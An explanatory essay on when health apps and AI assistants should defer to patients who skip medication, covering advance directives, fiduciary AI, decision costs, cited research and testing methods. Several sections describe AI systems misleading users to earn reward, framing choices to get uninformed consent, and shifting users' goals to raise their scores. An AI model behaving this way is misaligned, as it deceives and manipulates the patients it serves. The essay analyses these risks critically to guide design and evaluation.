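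Loss of capacity is a reason to follow the directive even if we don't accept the long-run standard. A person who refuses medicine under the delusion that it is poison has misunderstood the options. This refusal fits Bernheim and Taubinsky's definition of a mistake, so even someone who normally defers to choices can set it aside. The case is harder when the person understands the treatment but weighs it differently, for example because depression has made survival seem worthless. Calling this a loss of capacity comes closer to judging the person's values.

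Some scholars would give capacity less weight in deciding when a directive applies. Gergel and colleagues list proposals to apply directives whether or not the person has capacity, to apply them when the risk of harm is high, to give a person's long-term values priority over those they hold when ill, and to treat capacity as a matter of degree. Each would allow earlier treatment but would also let clinicians override someone who may still be able to decide.

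Timing is the main practical difficulty. A directive is most useful early in an episode, before the person has spent their savings or attempted suicide, but at that stage they may still have capacity. Only 12 of the people who wrote explanations raised this concern. Gergel and colleagues are reassured by how many described a clear shift from healthy to distorted thinking. However, these people were describing past episodes, and a shift that is obvious in hindsight may be much harder for a clinician to recognize as it happens.

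### Objections from patients and from human rights bodies

Of the 65 opponents who explained their view, 33 had practical worries, for example that a directive could go out of date if they changed their mind and forgot to rewrite it. Twenty-six, including some of the same people, argued that what they think during an episode can still be valid. One described manic periods as happy and productive and didn't want treatment for them, but expected that no psychiatrist would accept this. Directives are voluntary, so that person need not sign one, but a doctor or relative might pressure them to.

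Twenty-six of the opponents objected on grounds such as autonomy and human rights. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. This objection is hard to answer by pointing to the earlier consent, because the person's complaint is that consent given last year shouldn't remove the right to say no today.

The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and calls for an end to involuntary treatment and the assessment of mental capacity, although it supports advance planning. Abolition would protect people who never wanted forced treatment, but it would also stop others from arranging treatment that they want and know they will later refuse. Gergel and colleagues argue that people who want such advance directives should have a say in what counts as respecting their rights. That is fair, but their survey can't show that someone who supports a directive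 when well would still support it after staff had used force to carry it out.

Patient A, by contrast, has capacity every morning, has not asked anyone to use force, and risks little by missing one tablet. Tapping "hold me to this" in an app shouldn't count as a directive, because people often accept commitment contracts by mistake or out of politeness.

### Should an AI system owe its users loyalty?

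A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care toward the person they serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains how to build systems for organizations that have such duties. Benthall and Shekman say the duties exist because clients are vulnerable to an expert with more knowledge and power, and because no contract can list in advance everything the expert should do. Both reasons apply to a patient who uses an app that decides when to send health advice.

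A duty of loyalty would clearly help Patient B. If a pharmacy's app earns money from every refill, its operator has a reason to interpret B's missed tablets as forgetfulness and keep sending reminders. A loyal operator would have to put B's interests first. Benthall and Shekman list proposals for AI assistants that include avoiding conflicts of interest and being open about what the system is optimizing.

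The duty is less helpful with Patient A. In Benthall and Shekman's procedure, the designer has to work out a person's best interests before the system can be loyal to that person. Someone who follows A's plan and someone who follows A's choice on the day could both sincerely claim to be loyal.

The law sometimes fills this gap with an expert standard. Under the prudent investor rule, a trustee must manage money according to modern portfolio theory rather than each beneficiary's wishes. A similar rule for patients might have software follow treatment guidelines. This would probably suit A, but it would push B toward tablets that B has good reason to refuse. The duty to obtain informed consent already guards against this in health care.

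But software can weaken that safeguard. Benthall and Shekman warn that a system trained to reach a target can learn to present choices in ways that get uninformed consent from users. With a present-biased patient, it may only need to choose when to ask. A system rewarded for agreement to treatment could learn to ask A about next week's tablets, while one rewarded for cutting drug costs could learn to ask about today's tablet when it is due. Each would get a genuine answer from A that suited its operator. It is also unclear how far the duty reaches, since its application to computer systems was still unsettled law when they wrote in 2023.

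### Should an AI system help people form their preferences?

All of these proposals assume that A's preferences exist before the system gets involved. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people come to want, so designers should set limits on that influence. They propose five constraints on a system:

- It should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and longer-term values.
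- The person should approve of the outcome when looking back.
- The system should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Requiring later approval is attractive in A's case because A might be grateful for the reminders after a year. But A would give that approval after the system had influenced them, and an app could also earn it by persuading A to stop worrying about strokes. The limit on influence is meant to prevent this.

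Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing a person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as no intervention. If $\Delta_t$ is the gap in period $t$, a system must keep

$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_t \le M \text{ in every period},$$

where $B$ is a total budget and $M$ is a cap. They intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits the size of the gap, however slowly it opens.

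The budget also penalizes lasting success. Suppose a program raises A's $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.6, and $\beta$ would otherwise have stayed at 0.4. If the effect lasts 52 weeks, it uses 0.2 × 52 = 10.4 of the budget. If it lasts only four weeks, it uses 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the longer improvement counts as 13 times as much influence.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may leave them trapped. Nina would be an example if she wants to quit smoking. They discuss a stricter rule by Carroll and colleagues, which lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Like the rule that follows only what all choices agree on, it doesn't favor one of the person's conflicting preferences over another, and Kanwal and Tran expect that it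 would often recommend doing nothing. For a system to do more, its designer has to say which changes in a person count as improvements, and Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework doesn't settle this.

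## Set and test the rule by which a health system defers

When a bottle sensor shows that a patient has skipped this morning's tablet, a health app can respond in four main ways:

- **Follow the current choice.** The app records the skip and does nothing.
- **Press the stated aim.** It sends repeated reminders, warns of the risk or alerts the clinic, because the patient once said they wanted to take the drug.
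- **Ask.** It asks whether the patient forgot, felt ill or decided not to take it, and acts on the answer.
- **Offer help the patient can switch off.** It makes a reminder or a call with a pharmacist available, and stops for good if the patient says so.

### When asking is worth the trouble

The best response depends on how likely the skip is to be a lapse and how bad each mistake would be. Let $p$ be the chance that it is a lapse. Suppose that accepting a lapse costs the patient 10, pressing someone who has made a real decision costs 4, and answering a question costs 1. The expected costs are

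$$\text{accept: } 10p \qquad \text{press: } 4(1-p) \qquad \text{ask: } 1.$$

Asking is better than accepting when $p$ is above 0.10, and better than pressing when $p$ is below 0.75. An app that couldn't ask should switch from accepting to pressing at 4/14, or about 0.29.

Patients sometimes give wrong answers. If 10% are wrong in each direction and the app acts on them, asking costs

$$1 + 0.1 \times 10p + 0.1 \times 4(1-p) = 1.4 + 0.6p,$$

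and the range in which it beats both accepting and pressing narrows to between about 0.15 and 0.57.

The health system can also offer help. Suppose the offer prevents half of all lapses and causes a loss of only 0.5 for a patient who doesn't want the drug, because they can switch the help off. Its expected loss is $5p + 0.5(1-p)$.

| Chance of a lapse | Accept | Offer | Ask | Press | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
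| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.8 | Accept |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | Offer |
| 0.33 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 | Ask |
| 0.61 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | Press |

The last two rows describe the new patient whose log looked like those of A, B and C. Before the clinic asks anything, the chance of present bias is one third, so asking is best. If the patient says that preventing a stroke matters and that the tablets don't make them ill, the chance of present bias rises to 61%. Pressing then looks slightly better than asking again, despite a one-in-four chance that the patient cares little about the benefit.

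If the patient instead says that the tablets do make them ill, the chance of a lapse falls to 11%. The calculation then favors making an offer, ideally of a gentler drug rather than a reminder.

The calculation also assumes that pressing always works, yet HeartStrong's program of reminders and rewards barely changed adherence. Finding out that a skip was a lapse is useful only if the app can do something about it, so if pressing prevents 30% of lapses, asking is worthwhile only if $p$ is above 0.33, even when every answer is right.

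### Who should set the costs

The penalties of 10, 4 and 1 are only illustrations, and the best rule changes with them. Missing one blood-pressure tablet usually does little harm. If the penalty for accepting that lapse is 1 instead of 10, and the penalty for asking is also 1, asking is never worthwhile. For a drug that prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney, the penalty for accepting a lapse might be 100, and the app should ask whenever the chance of a lapse is above 1%.

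Doctors can best estimate how much a missed dose raises the risk of harm. But only the patient can say how bad that harm would be for them, or how annoying it is to get a fifth message in a week. The company that runs the app should not decide how heavily to weigh a missed dose or an extra message if it earns money from refills or from the time people spend in the app.

Few patients will want to put numbers on these things, but they could answer a simpler question, such as whether they would rather the app bothered them too often or sometimes failed to help when they wanted it. Somebody still has to choose the settings for patients who don't answer, and the company should publish those settings so that doctors and patients can object to them.

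### Why a refusal limits pressing

The calculation treats a patient's "no" only as evidence about $p$. If the app estimates a high enough probability that the patient will regret skipping the tablet, it will press the patient to take it, even after a refusal. If it sends a message after each of 1,000 skips, and each skip has an 80% chance of being a lapse, about 200 of those messages will go to people who had decided to skip the tablet.

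A patient capable of deciding may refuse treatment even if they will regret it. The app should therefore not press a patient who has clearly refused, however high $p$ is. It can ask again when something relevant changes, such as when a new test result arrives or a gentler drug becomes available. It can also keep pressing patients who have asked it to, until they cancel that request.

There is also a practical reason for this limit. Patients who find that an honest "no" brings more messages will stop answering honestly. If the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 25%, asking is better than both accepting and pressing only when $p$ is between about 0.24 and 0.36, so an app that overrides its patients soon gains little from asking them.

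### Systems that take the goal as given

Researchers have proposed several systems that effectively set $p$ to 1. Shin, Swaroop and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a physical therapy app that gains a point for every session the user does and loses one for every session skipped. They assume that the app and the user have the same goal.

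Their app can make exercise less of a burden, make quitting feel like a bigger loss (for example, by counting a "streak" of active days), direct attention to the future, or raise the user's estimate of the chance that exercise will work. In their simulations, the app scores best by raising that estimate when the user is far-sighted and close to recovery. But this user already knows that a session has a 60% chance of leading to progress, so raising the estimate makes them overconfident. An app that earns points only for completed sessions can therefore score higher by misleading people, even though nobody intended to reward deception.

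Nofshin and colleagues developed this approach further. In their model, treatment is a chain of steps that ends in recovery. Each session is a burden and may move the patient one step forward, while skipping may lead to lost progress or to quitting. Suppose every session succeeds and $k$ steps remain. If recovery is worth $G$, each session has a burden of $c$ and the patient discounts exponentially by $\delta$, then carrying on is worth

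$$\delta^k G - c\,(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{k-1}).$$

The app can help in two ways, both temporary. It can raise $\delta$, perhaps by guiding the patient to imagine the future vividly, or lower $c$, perhaps with encouragement or a reward. The table uses $G = 10$, $c = 2$ and $\delta = 0.5$, and treats quitting as worth 0.

| Steps left | Without help | With δ raised to 0.8 | With c lowered to 1 |
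|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | +6.0 | +4.0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | +2.8 | +1.0 |
| 3 | −2.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −3.1 | −1.8 | −1.3 |

Neither kind of help keeps this patient going at four steps from recovery. At three steps only the first kind works, at two steps both do, and at one step the patient needs no help. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the app's best plan in this model always follows the same three stages, though any of them can be missing. The app does nothing while help would be useless or not worth giving, then intervenes, then stops once the patient can manage alone. This spares patients some pointless messages, but an app that sends no messages isn't necessarily deferring to their decision.

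The app gains reward when the patient recovers, and loses it when the patient quits and each time it intervenes. This reward doesn't depend on how much the patient values recovery. Suppose a second patient discounts the future only lightly ($\delta = 0.9$) but values recovery at 4, because she has given up tennis and her shoulder is good enough for everything else. Carrying on is worth +1.6 to her one step from recovery, −0.6 at two steps and −2.5 at three, so she quits at the same points as the first patient.

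The patient is right to quit when she is three steps from recovery, because continuing would bring a total burden of 6 for a benefit of 4. The app records her quitting as a failure. If the app halved the burden of each session, she would continue from that point. That would be good for her if the exercises really became easier, but not if a badge only distracted her from the time she was giving up.

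Nofshin and colleagues say that their method should be used only for people who already have a long-term goal, and that the AI must not change that goal. This is sensible, but the app's reward doesn't enforce it. Someone has to check the goal before the program starts and again later, because the second patient may have wanted a full recovery when she signed up and changed her mind since.

The evidence for the method comes from simulations. It learned faster than the alternatives how to help simulated people whose behavior matched its model, and it did best in 9 of 12 tests where their behavior differed slightly from the model. But every method did worse when the burden of a session varied unpredictably, even one that was given the best plan at the start. This is a serious weakness because real patients have bad nights and painful days. The results also exclude simulated people who could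 not reach the goal even with the best plan.

### Goals that users set, and goals that designers fix

An obvious improvement is to let people choose what the app should pursue. *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that does this. The algorithm pools data from all users to learn the effect of each kind of message, such as how many extra steps people take after a reminder. It then picks the message whose predicted effect scores best on the user's own goals and preferences.

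Suppose a user wants to walk 8,000 steps a day, gets no extra satisfaction from walking more, and finds each additional reminder more annoying than the last. Her score is 0.7 times the share of the goal she reaches, minus 0.3 times $(n/4)^2$, where $n$ is the number of reminders.

| Reminders a day | Steps | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,000 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 8,000 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 9,500 | 0.40 |

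An app that maximized steps would send four reminders, but she would rather have one. Mandyam and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation, where constant notifications produced the most steps but left users worse off by their own standards.

They also surveyed 209 Americans about exercise, and 76% said they wanted to change how active they were. An app that assumed everyone wanted to walk more would be wrong about many of the rest. On average, money was the most popular kind of encouragement and notifications were the least. When the researchers combined these answers with data from a large gym study, their algorithm led to about as many simulated gym visits as one that maximized visits, while using methods people liked better.

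In one version of this simulation, the weight on users' preferences fell steadily to zero over four weeks, so that by the end the algorithm optimized only for gym visits. Mandyam and colleagues suggest that respecting preferences early on could build trust. But a patient who came to trust an app for that reason would have been misled if it later ignored their preferences. Developers who plan to do this should at least tell users at the start.

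Mandyam and colleagues have not tested the algorithm in a field trial. They acknowledge that it requires numerical goals, while people tend to say things like "I want to feel healthier in my body". Goals also change over time. The algorithm lets users update theirs, but the experiments did not test this.

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, instead fix the goal in advance. Their system recommends at most one treatment a day and receives a set reward whenever the patient follows the recommendation. They assume that clinical guidance can supply the value of each treatment. The system also receives a penalty when the patient's engagement is low, and the operator sets its size.

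The system learns how each patient's engagement responds to requests. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of following today's recommendation. If each request is tiring but success is encouraging, the chance tomorrow might be 48% after a success, 43% after a failure, and 50% after a day without a request. The system may therefore skip today's request to increase adherence later. The patient might think the app had accepted their decision, when it had only paused its requests and would resume them later.

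In tests on synthetic patients based on data from a trial about sitting less at work, the algorithm's worst-case losses were two to three times smaller than the next-best method's. These losses measure how far it fell short of the most reward it could have earned. They don't show whether the patients wanted the treatment, and the system would treat an informed refusal as low engagement.

### What the trials with real people reward

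Apps like these have already reached real users and vary in what they reward. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) uses data from four earlier studies, three about preparing to quit smoking and one about mental well-being. In two of the smoking studies, the reward was the effort people said they had put into preparatory activities. In the third, it was how far they had built up skills that help with quitting.

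Effort is a better measure of a smoker's own aim than the time they spend in the app, but it can still mislead. Nina might work hard at every exercise because she is conscientious, then smoke at the next party. She might also quit without doing any of the exercises.

If success is measured by counting correct doses, as in the diabetes texting trial, a patient's decision to stop taking the medication counts as a failure. The exercise trial ADAPT instead rewards good feelings about being active. This better accommodates people who prefer to exercise less than a designer might want, but someone can dislike exercise and still want its benefits.

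A new app has no data about its own users, so its designers may consider simulating some. Albers and colleagues used language models to predict how people in the four studies would respond. The predictions were about as useful as those of human raters, but less useful than data from real users. Language models may also represent poorer people and racial minorities less well. If an app started with such predictions, its estimates of $p$ might be wrong most often for the patients who have the most trouble paying for their medicine.

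### Changing the treatment instead

A doctor who expects patients to drop a treatment can offer an easier one. *Doctor decision making with time inconsistent patients* (Irvine, van der Pol and Phimister, 2022) reports an experiment testing whether people would do this. In it, 109 students, about a third of them studying medicine, treated computer-simulated patients. In each of ten rounds, the students recommended one of seven treatments to each of five patients, then saw which patients had completed their treatment.

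In the simulation, 70% of patients were naive and had a $\beta$ of 0.42, while the rest had no present bias. All had a $\delta$ of 0.9. The table compares the treatment with the highest long-run worth to a milder one.

| | Side effects | Later benefit | Worth on the day to a present-biased patient | Worth by the long-run standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger treatment | 18 | 44 | −1.4 | 21.6 |
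| Milder treatment | 14 | 38 | +0.4 | 20.2 |

Every patient would accept either treatment in advance, but present-biased patients would then drop the stronger one. Prescribing the stronger treatment to everyone would produce an average benefit of 0.3 × 21.6 = 6.5, compared with 20.2 for the milder one. With these figures, the milder treatment is better for the group if more than about 6.5% of patients are present-biased.

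The students did not know how many were. By the last round, those whose pay depended on their patients' results chose the milder treatment 81.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for those on a fixed salary. In both groups, the patients' results also determined a donation to a local health charity, which may be why many salaried students adapted too.

Unlike pressing, this response doesn't require anyone to act against what they want on the day. But it leaves each patient without present bias 1.4 worse off, and Irvine and colleagues suggest that ideally patients would choose from a menu. A menu wouldn't work for the naive patients in their model, who would choose the stronger treatment because it looks better in advance and then drop it.

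An app could start everyone on the stronger treatment and switch those who stopped to the milder one. If patients needed repeated courses, this approach would take about 34 courses to do better than giving everyone the milder treatment from the start, because every present-biased patient would waste the first course.

The experiment also held the reason for stopping constant. If the same 70% had stopped because they couldn't afford either drug, switching to the milder one would have left each of the other patients 1.4 worse off and helped nobody. Irvine and colleagues add that present bias may be more common in poorer areas, in which case doctors who adapted to it would give patients there less effective treatment.

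### What developers tell their assistants to do

Chatbots also give health advice, and their developers have published general guidance for cases where a user's request may conflict with the user's longer-term interests. OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Spec's five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

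According to a passage in Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out and help them reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will conclude "as a decision the user has already made".

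If Patient A tells ChatGPT at 7 a.m. that they are skipping their tablet, this guidance would let it mention A's earlier plan and ask whether something has changed. ChatGPT should then accept the answer. This is close to the rule of asking, but it also limits how much ChatGPT can press A.

Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is arguably one of these, since it happens once and many people would be glad of the warning. But A skips about 200 tablets a year, and a chatbot that raised A's plan every time would become a nuisance. The email example doesn't help the chatbot decide when to stop.

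OpenAI has also explained why it doesn't want models to act on their own view of what is good. Writing about an earlier version of the Spec, it said that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey on that basis, it would be judging moral questions "at a very broad level". The same concern applies to a health app whose designers think everyone should care about strokes as much as they do.

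Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The constitution allows for reliance on Claude that the person would endorse on reflection, a standard similar to the reflective goal. Anthropic says that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behavior through training, but that Claude's outputs may not always match it.

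Neither company gives its model a number for $p$ or for how bad a mistake would be. This lets the model adapt to the person, but two patients in the same position could get different treatment depending on how they phrase a message. The only way to find out whether this happens is to test the model on many versions of the same case.

The law sets a looser limit. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. An app that frightened people into taking a dangerous drug might break this rule, but one that sent Patient B five unwanted reminders a week almost certainly would not. Developers therefore can't rely on the law to decide when an app should stop pressing a patient.

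### Testing the rule before and after release

A developer can start by testing the rule on invented patients whose values are known. The system could receive identical pill-bottle logs for three patients, along with messages in which patient A asks for help, patient B refuses twice and gives a reason, and patient C reports dizziness. The system fails if it sends B more reminders after the refusals, or if it sends C reminders without offering a different drug.

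The health system should next check whether it estimates $p$ correctly. Suppose it gives each of 100 skips a 30% chance of being a lapse and then asks the patients about them. If 10% of answers are wrong in each direction, about 34 patients should say they lapsed (27 real lapses and 7 mistaken answers). If 60 say so, the system is underestimating how often skips are lapses and leaving too many people without help.

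If a system asks only when $p$ is in the middle of the range, this check can't show whether the skips the system accepts without asking are really decisions. The system should therefore also ask about a small random share of those skips, perhaps one in 20.

After release, the clinic can randomly assign patients to different rules, such as asking or offering help, and compare the results. It should decide beforehand what counts as failure.

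| Test | What failure looks like | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Later endorsement | Patients say the app was wrong to step in, or wrong to leave them alone | Those who disliked it most have left |
| Dropout | More people leave under one rule than another, especially after they refuse treatment | Streaks and other features that make leaving costly |
| Complaints | People report feeling nagged or judged, or messages continue after they switch them off | Politeness, or no easy way to complain |
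| Results for people who refused for good reasons | The app presses them, or they restart a drug that makes them ill | A good average for everyone else |
| Change in aims | Patients' aims move toward whatever earns the app more reward | The app's scores improve |

A clinic can overstate how many patients endorse an app's reminders if it surveys only those who still use the app. Suppose 1,000 patients start using it, 400 leave, and 90% of the rest say the reminders were right. Those 540 patients are only 54% of those who started. The clinic should also contact people who left, and it should ask on ordinary mornings as well as in a calm review, since A judges the tablet differently when it isn't time to take it.

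Albers and colleagues and Pulick and colleagues both point out that dropout is common in these apps. A clinic therefore needs a comparison group to know how much of it the rule caused. Some people leave because they have formed a habit and no longer need help. A one-question exit form could distinguish them from people who left because they were fed up.

Complaints undercount the problem because complaining takes courage, which is also why patients often don't tell doctors they disagree. Switching off a reminder takes less courage, so the clinic should count that too. It should also check whether some groups never complain, for example because the form is only in English.

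Patients who refuse for good reasons need a separate analysis because there may be few of them, and an average over all patients can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 90% of patients are like A and gain 0.17 a day from a support program, while 10% are like B and lose 0.16. The average is a gain of about 0.14 a day, even though the program makes every patient like B worse off. A good result is also less reassuring when it comes from few patients. If the app presses none of 100 patients who refuse for good reasons, the true rate at which it presses such patients could still be as high as about 3%.

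Changes in aims are the hardest to judge. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues show that systems trained to satisfy people's preferences can have an incentive to change those preferences. They compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for, and each either allowed harmful influence or made the system too cautious to be useful.

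An app that pursues goals set by its users could easily have this problem. Suppose a man wants to walk 10,000 steps a day and manages it on 40% of days. If the app persuades him to aim for 5,000, he may reach his goal on 90% of days, which would more than double the app's score even if he walks less. Mandyam and colleagues could not have seen this in their simulations, because the algorithm's messages had no effect on what the simulated users wanted.

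A clinic could look for such changes by randomly assigning patients to the adaptive app or a plain reminder, then asking both groups about their aims on a form the app doesn't control. Suppose each group has 200 people, and after six months 24% of the app group have lowered their aims, compared with 12% of the reminder group. The difference of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

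Some patients may still have changed their aims for good reasons, such as learning that 10,000 steps was unrealistic or that walking less would do them nearly as much good. The clinic can ask them why and check whether the information they got from the app was true. It can also turn off the app's suggestions for a few weeks. If the old aims return, the suggestions were probably sustaining the new ones, and the clinic should stop using them until it knows how they work.
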